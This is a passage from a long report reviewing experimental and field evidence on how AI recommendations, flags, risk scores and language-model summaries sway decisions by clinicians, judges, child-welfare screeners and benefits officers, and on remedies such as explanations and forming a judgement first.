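The hotline experiment is good evidence for treating recommendations more strictly than information, as the EU exemptions and the American rules on medical software both do. It kept the model's signal the same and changed only how it was presented, and the presentation affected the decisions of professionals as well as the public.

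The evidence is stronger on whether people follow the output than on whether they end up biased. For clinicians, the 95% confidence intervals for following a biased recommendation (1.81 to 4.40) and a biased flag (0.57 to 1.33) don't overlap. But the interval for racial disparity with biased flags (0.76 to 1.65) includes the 1.54 found with recommendations, so flags could have produced a disparity of the same size. The researchers also stated race and religion openly in the text, and they accept that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have brought out biases participants already had.

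The flag also differs from a summary. Every participant read the same account of the call, and the flag added one label to it. An officer reading a summary of a claimant's file may see nothing else, so she has less information for correcting the software. The European Commission's draft guidelines would also probably treat a flag for violence as an evaluation of the case, which would put it in the same category as a recommendation.

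Philosophers have objected to the distinction too. *Owning Decisions*, for example, accepts that descriptive systems avoid some obvious problems of recommendations but argues that the information they provide isn't neutral or value-free. This argument is conceptual, but an experiment on summaries can test whether the lack of neutrality changes what readers think.

### Summaries that recommend nothing

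Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran such an experiment with 2,004 American adults. They preregistered it, publishing their main hypotheses in advance. Each participant looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

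Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. A language model had written it from the same twelve results, instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no information that the control group lacked. The experiment is closer to Summary A and Summary B than the hotline experiment was, because each version faithfully reported a different selection of material from the same results.

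On a six-point scale, benefit summaries made attitudes to the product or practice 0.38 points more favourable than in the control group, and harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is small to moderate, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. For an office comparing a benefit summary with a harm summary, the relevant difference is 0.77 points. Participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so extra reading time doesn't explain the result.

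The effects on people's intentions were weaker. Harm summaries changed intentions and support for restrictive policies by about a third of a point, while benefit summaries had no clear effect on either. But Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of the two kinds of summary, so the results don't show that only harm summaries work.

Participants answered immediately after viewing a static page whose links they couldn't open, and the median participant finished in under five minutes. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided. The experiment shows that selection and emphasis can change attitudes, but how much they would do so in an office would depend on how one-sided summaries are when nobody has asked for a slant.

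### How often language models change the tone of a text

Alessa and colleagues studied unintended slant in LLM summaries of news interviews and product reviews. In the July 2025 version of the study, they reported that 21.86% of summaries changed the tone of the source and 5.94% gave too much weight to its opening. After testing more models, they reported 26.42% and 10.12% in the December version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025).

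The two models they added were newer than the others but changed the tone more often. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, changed the sentiment of 41.9% of news interviews, against 21.9% for Meta's older Llama 3. These rates are a poor guide to any particular current product, but they are a reason not to assume that a newer model is more neutral.

Some of the measured shifts may be errors by the language model that judged the tone. Its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings in 92% of a test sample. If it made independent errors on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, those errors would produce apparent shifts in about 15% of pairs. The real contribution is probably smaller, because reviews that are hard to label tend to have summaries that are too.

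Most shifts were also mild. In the July figures, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, and complete reversals were rare. A peer reviewer pointed out that a slight change of tone can be reasonable editorial judgement, and that the study had no human summarisers for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't say whether the models were better or worse than people. The missing comparison matters for the benefits office, because a clerk might have written the summaries before the software did, and would also have chosen what to put first.

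The same reviewer objected that nobody had tested whether the changes affected human decisions, so the researchers added an experiment. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, for products such as headsets and radios. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for readers of the originals. The university and the paper describe this as "32% more likely", but the rise is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms. Readers of the summaries would also pay 4.5% more.

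This effect is very large, in large part because the researchers chose summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. Only about 4% of product-review summaries did that in the July figures. The experiment therefore shows how badly distorted summaries can affect purchases, and an average summary would presumably have a much smaller effect.

AI summaries can also be biased toward repeated content. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries over-represent fake reviews, because fake reviews resemble one another and the software extracts common themes. Similarly, a phrase that one assessor copied into five successive reports might get more weight in a claimant's summary, though this is speculation.

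### Summaries before and after the source

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a summary influences people more when they read it before the source. In their preregistered experiment, 278 American adults considered buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a pack of bin bags. They read the seller's description of each product and rated it. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, rated the product again, and read four actual reviews before giving a final rating. The other half read the reviews before the summary.

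The researchers took summaries from Amazon and rewrote them into positive and negative versions covering the same features. The table shows how far attitudes shifted, on average, towards the view in the summary, on a five-point scale. These shifts are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model for a person with an average prior rating.

| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
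|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

A negative summary moved ratings by almost a point and a half when it came before the reviews, and by less than half as much when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews.

Xu and colleagues also tested placement and found a much smaller effect. A summary at the top of the search page affected attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, and placement made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. The studies' designs probably explain most of the difference in results. The search page displayed everything at once, so participants could read the parts in any order, whereas Wang and colleagues controlled the order and asked for a rating after each stage.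 Wang and colleagues' figures also describe the shift when a summary appears, and reviews that participants read afterwards could undo part of that shift before the final rating.

The experiments also differ on whether negative text influences people more than positive text. It clearly did for products, but Xu and colleagues found no significant difference for health topics. One possible reason is that participants in the shopping experiment started from a seller's description, which left more room for bad news to lower a rating than for good news to raise it. A benefits officer's file isn't written to sell anything, so the negative Summary B wouldn't necessarily have five times the effect of a positive one.

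Participants were poor at noticing the AI summary's influence. It moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only about 16%. This is another reason not to rely on the asylum decision-makers' own impression that summaries had not influenced them.

### Experiments with doctors

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested whether less prescriptive advice helps doctors resist a model's mistakes. They gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult cases each of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physician chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already scored every option without seeing the AI advice, and the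 researchers counted how often physicians chose a top-scoring one.

The researchers gave each physician one of three kinds of advice, and withheld it in one randomly chosen case.

| Advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
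| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw a list of options to avoid. No format led to significantly different results from giving no advice, so the experiment does not show that AI advice improved treatment.

The recommendations were mostly poor, yet physicians made good use of them. One physician wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Physicians chose the exact treatment the model recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was about as large for bad recommendations as for good ones. But when the recommendation was poor, many moved to a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs. A log that recorded only whether a physician accepted the advice would not show these partial shifts.

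This result conflicts with the simple lesson of the hotline experiment that less prescriptive output is safer. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Hotline participants could only follow the model or reject it, while physicians could follow it in part. Sivaraman and colleagues also measured the quality of decisions, whereas the hotline researchers measured racial and religious disparities, and output that leaves people unbiased doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Finally, the sepsis experiment compared three ways of giving advice, including a list of treatments to avoid, and didn't test a neutral description of the patient.

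AI output can also influence decisions indirectly. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a preregistered trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits over a month at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly chose physicians whose patients could consult a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot advised the patients, but clinical decisions moved in the direction of its advice. Someone classifying the chatbot's risk by its intended purpose would see a tool for informing patients and could easily overlook its effect on doctors' decisions.

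### Recruiters, lawyers and judges

Recommendations had a similar effect in hiring experiments to the one in the hotline experiment. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, participants selected candidates from different groups at equal rates. The system recommended candidates explicitly, so the result supports strict rules for hiring tools that rank or recommend, but it doesn't settle how to treat a tool that writes a three-line CV summary.

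The clearest null result for summaries comes from *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), in which 206 law students had to find passages in legal complaints and judge the complaints' quality. Some students had a one-sentence AI summary of the complaint, some had AI highlighting of important passages, some had both, and some had neither. The summaries did not change any measure of speed or quality.

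This is reassuring about ordinary, unslanted summaries, but it doesn't contradict the search experiment. The law students had to work with the complaint itself, which a single sentence could hardly replace. The researchers measured whether summaries made the work better or faster, but didn't compare summaries with different emphases, so they were unlikely to detect a framing effect.

Experiments with judges have mostly tested risk scores. Nielsen and colleagues describe two randomised trials in which American judges received a score for defendants awaiting trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, preliminary results showed that the score had little overall effect on decisions, though it tended to widen existing differences between men and women. In Polk County, Iowa, judges set more lenient conditions in some cases and harsher ones in others. Even a numerical score, which most classification rules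 treat as influential, can thus change individual outcomes while barely changing the average.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 1,559 judges in Pakistan, that varied access to an AI assistant and the accompanying training but not the framing of the assistant's answers. None of these experiments gave caseworkers two different summaries of the same person's file, which is the comparison that matters most for the benefits office.

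### Testing the remedies

Explanations are a popular remedy because, in theory, people who see an AI system's reasons can tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that appears to support this. It measured appropriate reliance, the share of trials in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. This share rose from 61.8% with overall advice alone to 63.9% with explanations, and to 66.9% when people also saw separate advice for each type of data.

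The AI was right in 75% of trials, so anyone who followed it every time would have scored 75%. Participants who saw explanations scored higher because they followed the AI more often, and they were no better at telling correct advice from flawed advice. With a less accurate model, following it more often could have made their decisions worse.

Other results on explanations are mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, or improved understanding without changing reliance. Explanations that demand more of users may work better. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Explanations would still be of limited use against Summary B, because a summary doesn't give a verdict to explain.

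The evidence for labels and warnings is weak. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. This may be because people are already sceptical of AI output, as participants in the shopping experiment were, so a general warning to be sceptical adds little. A specific warning, such as "this summary leaves out two medical letters", might do more, because readers would know where to look.

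There is better evidence for having people form a judgement before they see the output. Half of the shoppers read the reviews and rated the product before they saw the summary, and the summary then changed their judgement less than half as much as it changed the other shoppers'. The benefits office could copy this by having officers read the main documents and note a provisional decision before opening the summary. This would take up much of the time the summary was meant to save, so it is probably more practical for close cases or a random sample than for every claim.

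Showing people the source text seems to counter a slanted summary only if they read it. The reviews in the shopping experiment corrected a misleading first impression, but participants had to view them as a separate step. On the mock search page, the original results were available to everyone, and the one-sided summaries still changed attitudes. The content could also explain the difference, since the reviews often flatly contradicted the summary while the search results were balanced. Under either explanation, merely letting officers open the file may do little to counter a summary's framing when the file agrees with the summary.

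Highlighting is a promising alternative to summarising. AI highlighting cut the law students' working time by about 30% without lowering any measure of quality, and left the full text in front of them. Combining it with summaries was less efficient than highlighting alone. Highlighting is selective too, so an officer whose software highlights only the missed appointments might read the file much as she would read Summary B, although she could still see the rest of the text.

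Providers can also try to fix the summaries themselves. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 technical methods, including a prompt that told the model not to change the text's sentiment and a procedure that summarised the beginning, middle and end separately. Some worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked for all of them, and some made the model less reliable in other ways. A provider would therefore have to test each fix on its own product.

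### From the experiment to the office

Most participants in these studies had little to lose. Picking the wrong camera for an imaginary friend, for example, has no real consequences. Alessa suspects that summaries could have an even more extreme effect when the stakes are high. The effect could also be weaker, since an officer whose decision determines whether a disabled man can pay his rent may read more carefully than a shopper. The Chinese hospital trial suggests that the influence persists when the stakes are real, but it can't show how large the effect would be in benefits decisions.

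Experience does not reliably protect people from being swayed by AI output. Clinicians were about as susceptible to biased recommendations as the public was. In the search experiment, people who knew more about a topic were harder to sway with benefit summaries, but not with harm summaries. An officer who has handled disability claims for ten years knows what usually matters in a file, so she may notice an omission that a new colleague might miss, such as how long the claimant can stand.

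The effects could grow stronger or weaker with long use. The sepsis physicians saw at most six cases and typically spent under two minutes on each, while an officer might read thousands of summaries in a year. She could learn that the software tends to omit medical letters and start checking for them, or she could find the first fifty summaries accurate and stop opening the files. A single session can't establish how the effects change over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends how to design experiments on this problem.

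Institutional pressure is even harder to reproduce. No participant had a queue of claimants, a monthly target or a manager who questioned departures from the summary. Targets would probably make people rely more on summaries, while a realistic chance that a tribunal would overturn a bad refusal might make them rely less.

An agency could close part of the gap with an experiment on its own staff. It would take closed claims, write two accurate summaries of each, and randomly give officers one or the other along with access to the file. No claimant would be at risk, and the agency could record who opened the file as well as what they decided. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 30% to 33%, it would need about 3,800 independent decisions in each group, and more if the same officers decided many of the cases. A test with a hundred decisions would very likely find no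 significant difference, even if the summaries had an effect of that size.

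## Studies of decisions before and after a system is introduced

Researchers who study a system in use can observe decisions made under real pressure, but they find it harder to make fair comparisons. When a benefits officer refuses a claim after reading an AI summary, researchers can't observe what she would have decided without it, so they must find comparable cases that officers decided without a summary.

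Much of the detailed evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges use risk scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that most of these tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The main studies cover events between the early 2000s and 2019, so the evidence is old by the standards of AI. But courts record both the score and the decision, which makes the tools' influence unusually easy to study.

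### Four ways to find a comparison

With *randomised provision*, a computer chooses at random which cases come with the AI output. The benefits office could give officers summaries for 500 of its 1,000 monthly claims and compare the refusal rates in the two halves. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conditions this design must meet. Nothing about a case may affect its chance of coming with the output, except characteristics that the researchers know and adjust for. Every kind of case must have some chance of being in either group. If the researchers also want to study what happens to people afterwards, the output may affect those people only through the decision. This condition would fail if a claimant behaved differently because he learned that software had summarised his file.

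Randomisation can also fail when the same officer decides claims with and without summaries. If she learns from the summaries to look at attendance first, she may do so in the claims without them too, and the estimate of the summaries' influence will be too small.

Offices often receive a system at different times, and studies of this *staggered introduction* compare offices that have the system with those that don't yet have it. Suppose one office starts using summaries in April and another in October. Between March and June, the refusal rate rises from 30% to 36% in the early office and from 28% to 31% in the late one. If the early office's rate would also have risen by three percentage points without the summaries, their estimated effect is the remaining three points. This estimate is valid only if the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They might not have if the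 ministry chose the early office because its backlog was getting worse. Early offices are also poor comparisons for late ones if the effect of the summaries in the early offices is still changing.

A *threshold comparison* is possible when a score triggers a recommendation at a fixed cut-off. Cases just above and just below the cut-off should be almost identical, so a sudden jump in decisions there probably comes from the recommendation. The comparison works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody can manipulate which side a case falls on. For example, an officer could invalidate it by re-entering a claimant's answers until his score dropped from 50 to 49. The result also applies only to cases near the cut-off. The method suits scores and flags better than the benefits office's summariser, which has no cut-off.

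A simple *before-and-after comparison* is the cheapest method, but it needs the strongest assumption, that nothing else affecting decisions changed at the same time. Researchers can weaken that assumption by using *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a group that never received the tool from the change in the group that did, as in the example of the two offices.

Weak designs are common. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk assessment tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers who pooled them rated the overall evidence as weak.

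### A randomised trial in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula turns the scores into a recommendation for the first court hearing. The judge can require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In the trial of the assessment, a judge saw it in a random half of cases, and researchers calculated it for the other half too.

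This table, calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, shows how often the judge required cash bail.

| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% of 344 cases | 51.6% of 335 cases |
| Signature bond | 14.9% of 599 cases | 11.4% of 613 cases |
| All cases | 25.2% of 943 cases | 25.6% of 948 cases |

The assessment made the judge harsher when it recommended cash bail and probably more lenient when it didn't. These effects almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed, and that rate alone doesn't show the assessment's influence.

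The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where she saw it and 69.9% of the cases where she didn't. The difference of 5.6 percentage points measures the recommendation's influence. A benefits office that logged only how often its officers agreed with a tool would overestimate the tool's influence, because people often reach the same decision without consulting it.

Measuring whether decisions improved is harder. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this *selective labels problem* by using the randomisation. Suppose each half of the trial contains the same unknown number of harmless defendants. The judge gives signature bonds to 600 of them without the assessment and 620 with it. She therefore imposed 20 fewer unnecessary cash bails with the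 assessment, whatever the total number of harmless defendants.

In the real data, the assessment made no significant difference to how often the judge misjudged defendants. Always following its recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, and so would always following Meta's language model Llama 3, which the researchers tested on the same information. The judge was therefore probably right to disregard many of the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that showing the assessment only in the most extreme cases would reduce mistakes about new crimes more than any other policy, but would cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

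The small overall effect may hide differences between groups. In an earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The assessment had no substantial effect on racial differences.

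These analyses use interim data, which for Ben-Michael and colleagues covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. The data also come from one county, and a different judge might have been easier to sway. A trial can protect people from a bad rollout only if officials wait for the results. After two and a half years of randomisation, Dane County decided to provide the assessment in all eligible in-custody cases from January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Its justice council heard the results of the study in January 2024 (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*).

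### Kentucky before and after recommendations

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the law. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only a little. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. More defendants missed court dates or committed crimes before trial. Stevenson found no change in racial disparities in detention after accounting for different regional trends.

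According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. The actual effect was much smaller, so a forecast based on simulating the software would have greatly overestimated the law's impact.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines a narrower part of the same reform. Kentucky's judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk before June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. Because the prediction stayed the same, Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendation by comparing these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom judges received no such recommendation.

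The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%. This estimate depends on the assumption that lenient decisions would have followed the same trend in both groups without the recommendation, and Albright found no sign of different trends beforehand. A comparison near the cut-off gave a similar relative effect. Because other things also changed at the cut-off, both before and after June 2011, Albright subtracted the earlier jump in decisions from the later one.

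Judges learned nothing new about a defendant from the recommendation, but Albright argues that they followed it because it reduced the blame they might face. If the police later bring a violent charge against someone a judge released, the judge can expect blame, but can share it with the legislature if the release followed an official recommendation. This explanation fits the results well, although court records can't show what judges were thinking. It also suggests that an output can influence people who fear blame even if they don't find it informative.

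Albright's results are compatible with Stevenson's. Albright studied whether judges required money bail, over a period that ended in 2013. Stevenson also studied whether defendants left jail, and found that the changes faded. Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it.

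Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the Public Safety Assessment in 2014, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county changed related policies at the same time and had already been using a different risk tool. The evaluation therefore provides encouraging evidence about the reforms as a whole, but much less evidence about the influence of the score.

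### Virginia's risk scores at sentencing

Virginia's courts introduced risk scores in the early 2000s for people convicted of nonviolent felonies or sex offences. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cut-off led to a recommendation against jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges were 6 percentage points less likely to lock up offenders just below the cut-off than those just above it, and gave them sentences about 23% shorter.

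Although the scores substantially influenced judges' decisions, they had no overall effect on sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the scores were introduced and found no net change in incarceration or sentence length, with a precise estimate. Judges apparently became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones. For example, if judges would have jailed half of the offenders near the cut-off without any score, they might now jail 47% of those just below it and 53% of those just above it. This would create a six-point gap at the cut-off but leave the average at 50%.

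Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that risk scores reduced reoffending, although jailing riskier people and sparing safer ones should reduce crime. One reason is that judges and the score's designers had different goals. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raised their scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration relative to older offenders by 4 percentage points, whereas strict compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 15. Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one.

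Judges protected many young people by overriding the score, but this did not always make outcomes fairer. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities grew across the state, but they did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high scores.

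Sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced the scores, although it had wanted longer sentences for high-risk offenders and the scores could only extend their recommended maximum. Offenders just above a cut-off did receive sentences 34% longer than those just below. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political protection when they wanted to be lenient, which resembles Albright's explanation for Kentucky. Checking the scores' accuracy or reading their stated purpose would not have revealed the overall fall.

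Judges also appeared to use the nonviolent scores less over time, so a study of the first year alone would have overstated the scores' lasting influence. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac still found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but led to harsher sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges' discretion was a failure therefore depends on how much one values leniency towards young defendants.

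### Overrides by child-welfare screeners and judges

Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. A software error showed screeners the wrong score for some calls, which gave researchers an accidental experiment.

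De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that call screeners changed their behaviour after they began using the tool, but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The screeners had heard the caller's account and could consult other records, so they had some basis for doubting a score that didn't fit. The comparison is informative as long as calls with wrong scores didn't differ in some other way that made screeners more sceptical.

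*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of the county's decisions. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, compared with a 9% gap in the screeners' actual decisions. This is good evidence that the screeners corrected the tool, but it isn't evidence that having the tool reduced the gap. That would require comparing their decisions with those they would have made without a score, not with the algorithm's alone.

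Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which only some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did not predict misconduct particularly well. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges picked out the useful part. An office's average override rate would not distinguish between the two groups.

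### Colonoscopies after doctors get used to AI

A system can also affect the decisions that people make without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done in the three months after.

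In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients' examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that regular use of AI made doctors less attentive when they worked without it.

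Loss of skill is a plausible explanation for the fall, but this study alone can't establish it, because the before-and-after design leaves room for other explanations. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, nearly doubled between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, such as the reason for their referral. Only 19 doctors took part, all of them experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. A stronger study would also have followed similar centres that never adopted the software over the same months.

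If the explanation is right, comparing decisions made with and without AI in the same period can mislead anyone measuring its influence. In the months after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so AI seems to help by about three points. But both rates are lower than the 28.4% they found before AI arrived. A hold-out, in which an office keeps deciding a random share of cases without the AI output, would show only the three-point advantage. The office would need records from before the introduction to detect the decline.

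### AI-written summaries in a hospital

Doctors at a Stanford-run hospital unit tested a language model on a task similar to the benefits summariser's. The system, MedAgentBrief, read each patient's notes overnight and drafted a summary of the hospital stay, which doctors could use when writing to the patient's outpatient doctors. Eleven doctors received the drafts by email for ten weeks in 2025. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026.

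Doctors used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges, or 57%. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2. They judged that, if sent unedited, 88 would have had no potential for harm, 11 might have caused mild harm and 1 would likely have caused moderate harm.

In Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the one case of likely moderate harm involved an omission. The draft correctly included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the treatment was complete and that the tablets were to prevent a different problem. Another doctor could have thought the tablets were a continuation of the treatment. Independent reviewers judged that the draft posed no risk, so even experts with the full record can disagree about which omissions matter.

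These results are reassuring about drafts that a doctor checks before sending, but doctors rated 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't. If they tended to discard the worst drafts without comment, the true error rates would be higher.

The pilot had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't measure whether the outpatient doctors who received the summaries treated patients differently. But Stanford University gives one example of a draft influencing the doctor who used it. April Liang, a hospital doctor, read a draft that helpfully highlighted a patient's anaemia, which she hadn't been fully aware of. The anaemia wasn't central to the hospital stay but mattered to the patient's regular doctor. Liang found the drafts most useful for patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before they went home. A doctor relying on memory would also find it hardest to notice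 omissions in these patients' summaries.

Doctors believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of at most three minutes, and the change in the median was not statistically significant. The logged median before the pilot was 10.7 minutes, so a saving of more than ten minutes would have eliminated almost the whole task. The researchers think correcting a draft felt like less effort than writing one. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but few doctors took part, and all of them knew they were using a new tool.

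The hospital used the tool routinely for six months after the pilot, then turned it off in April 2026 to switch to a similar product from its records supplier. The new product may omit different things, so the hospital can't assume that the pilot's results apply to it. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) describes the same problem across medicine, where a tool can change or disappear before a conventional trial of it ends. It reports on a meeting of more than sixty experts, who recommended faster evaluation methods, such as trials built into routine care, and noted that hospitals and developers have little incentive to evaluate tools rigorously or share the results.

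### How the field results compare with the laboratory

Recommendations had a smaller effect in court than in the hotline experiment. In Dane County, seeing a recommendation for cash bail multiplied the judge's odds of requiring it by about 1.4, while in the hotline experiment, biased recommendations to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82. One possible reason is that a judge has police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant in front of her, while a participant in an experiment may have only a short description and the AI output. This is not the whole explanation, because some laboratory studies of risk scores also found small effects. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

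Recommendations influenced decisions in both field and laboratory studies. Kentucky's judges had the same risk information before and after June 2011, but they changed their decisions when it came with a suggested action. This supports the hotline finding that people respond more to a recommendation than to a description, and it supports laws that treat recommendations more strictly. The judges may have responded for a different reason, since laboratory participants don't expect a newspaper to blame them for a release that goes wrong.

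Judges also use scores selectively, depending on their own aims, and their use can change over time. In Kentucky and Virginia, the scores' influence faded. The Polish doctors' unassisted work may have changed within three months. If an office measures a tool's influence only once, shortly after its introduction, that measurement could easily be too high or too low a year later.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges and that there is no evidence of over-reliance. This is a fair reading of the court studies, and it should ease the fear that judges will do whatever a computer suggests. The court studies are much weaker evidence about the effects of summaries. A judge who distrusts a risk score still knows the facts of the case, but a benefits officer who distrusts a summary may know nothing else about the claimant until she opens the file.

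There is little field evidence on that situation. The Home Office's asylum pilot compared only 334 decisions made with AI summaries and 95 made without them. If about half of claims succeed, a comparison this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points, but only about a 40% chance of detecting one of 10 points, the lower end of the recommendation's effect in Kentucky.

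## Cases in which approval missed an effect

Few offices run a comparison like the Dane County trial. Without one, evidence about a tool's influence tends to come from lawsuits, records requests and users' complaints. Three cases are unusually well documented: Chinook, a spreadsheet that Canadian officers use for visa applications; Smart Check, a model that picked welfare applications in Amsterdam for investigation; and an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. In each case an organisation had judged the tool fit for use. Unwanted effects then appeared with Smart Check and the ChatGPT update. Chinook's effect on decisions is still unknown, because nobody seems to have published a measurement of it.

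### Chinook, Canada's visa spreadsheet

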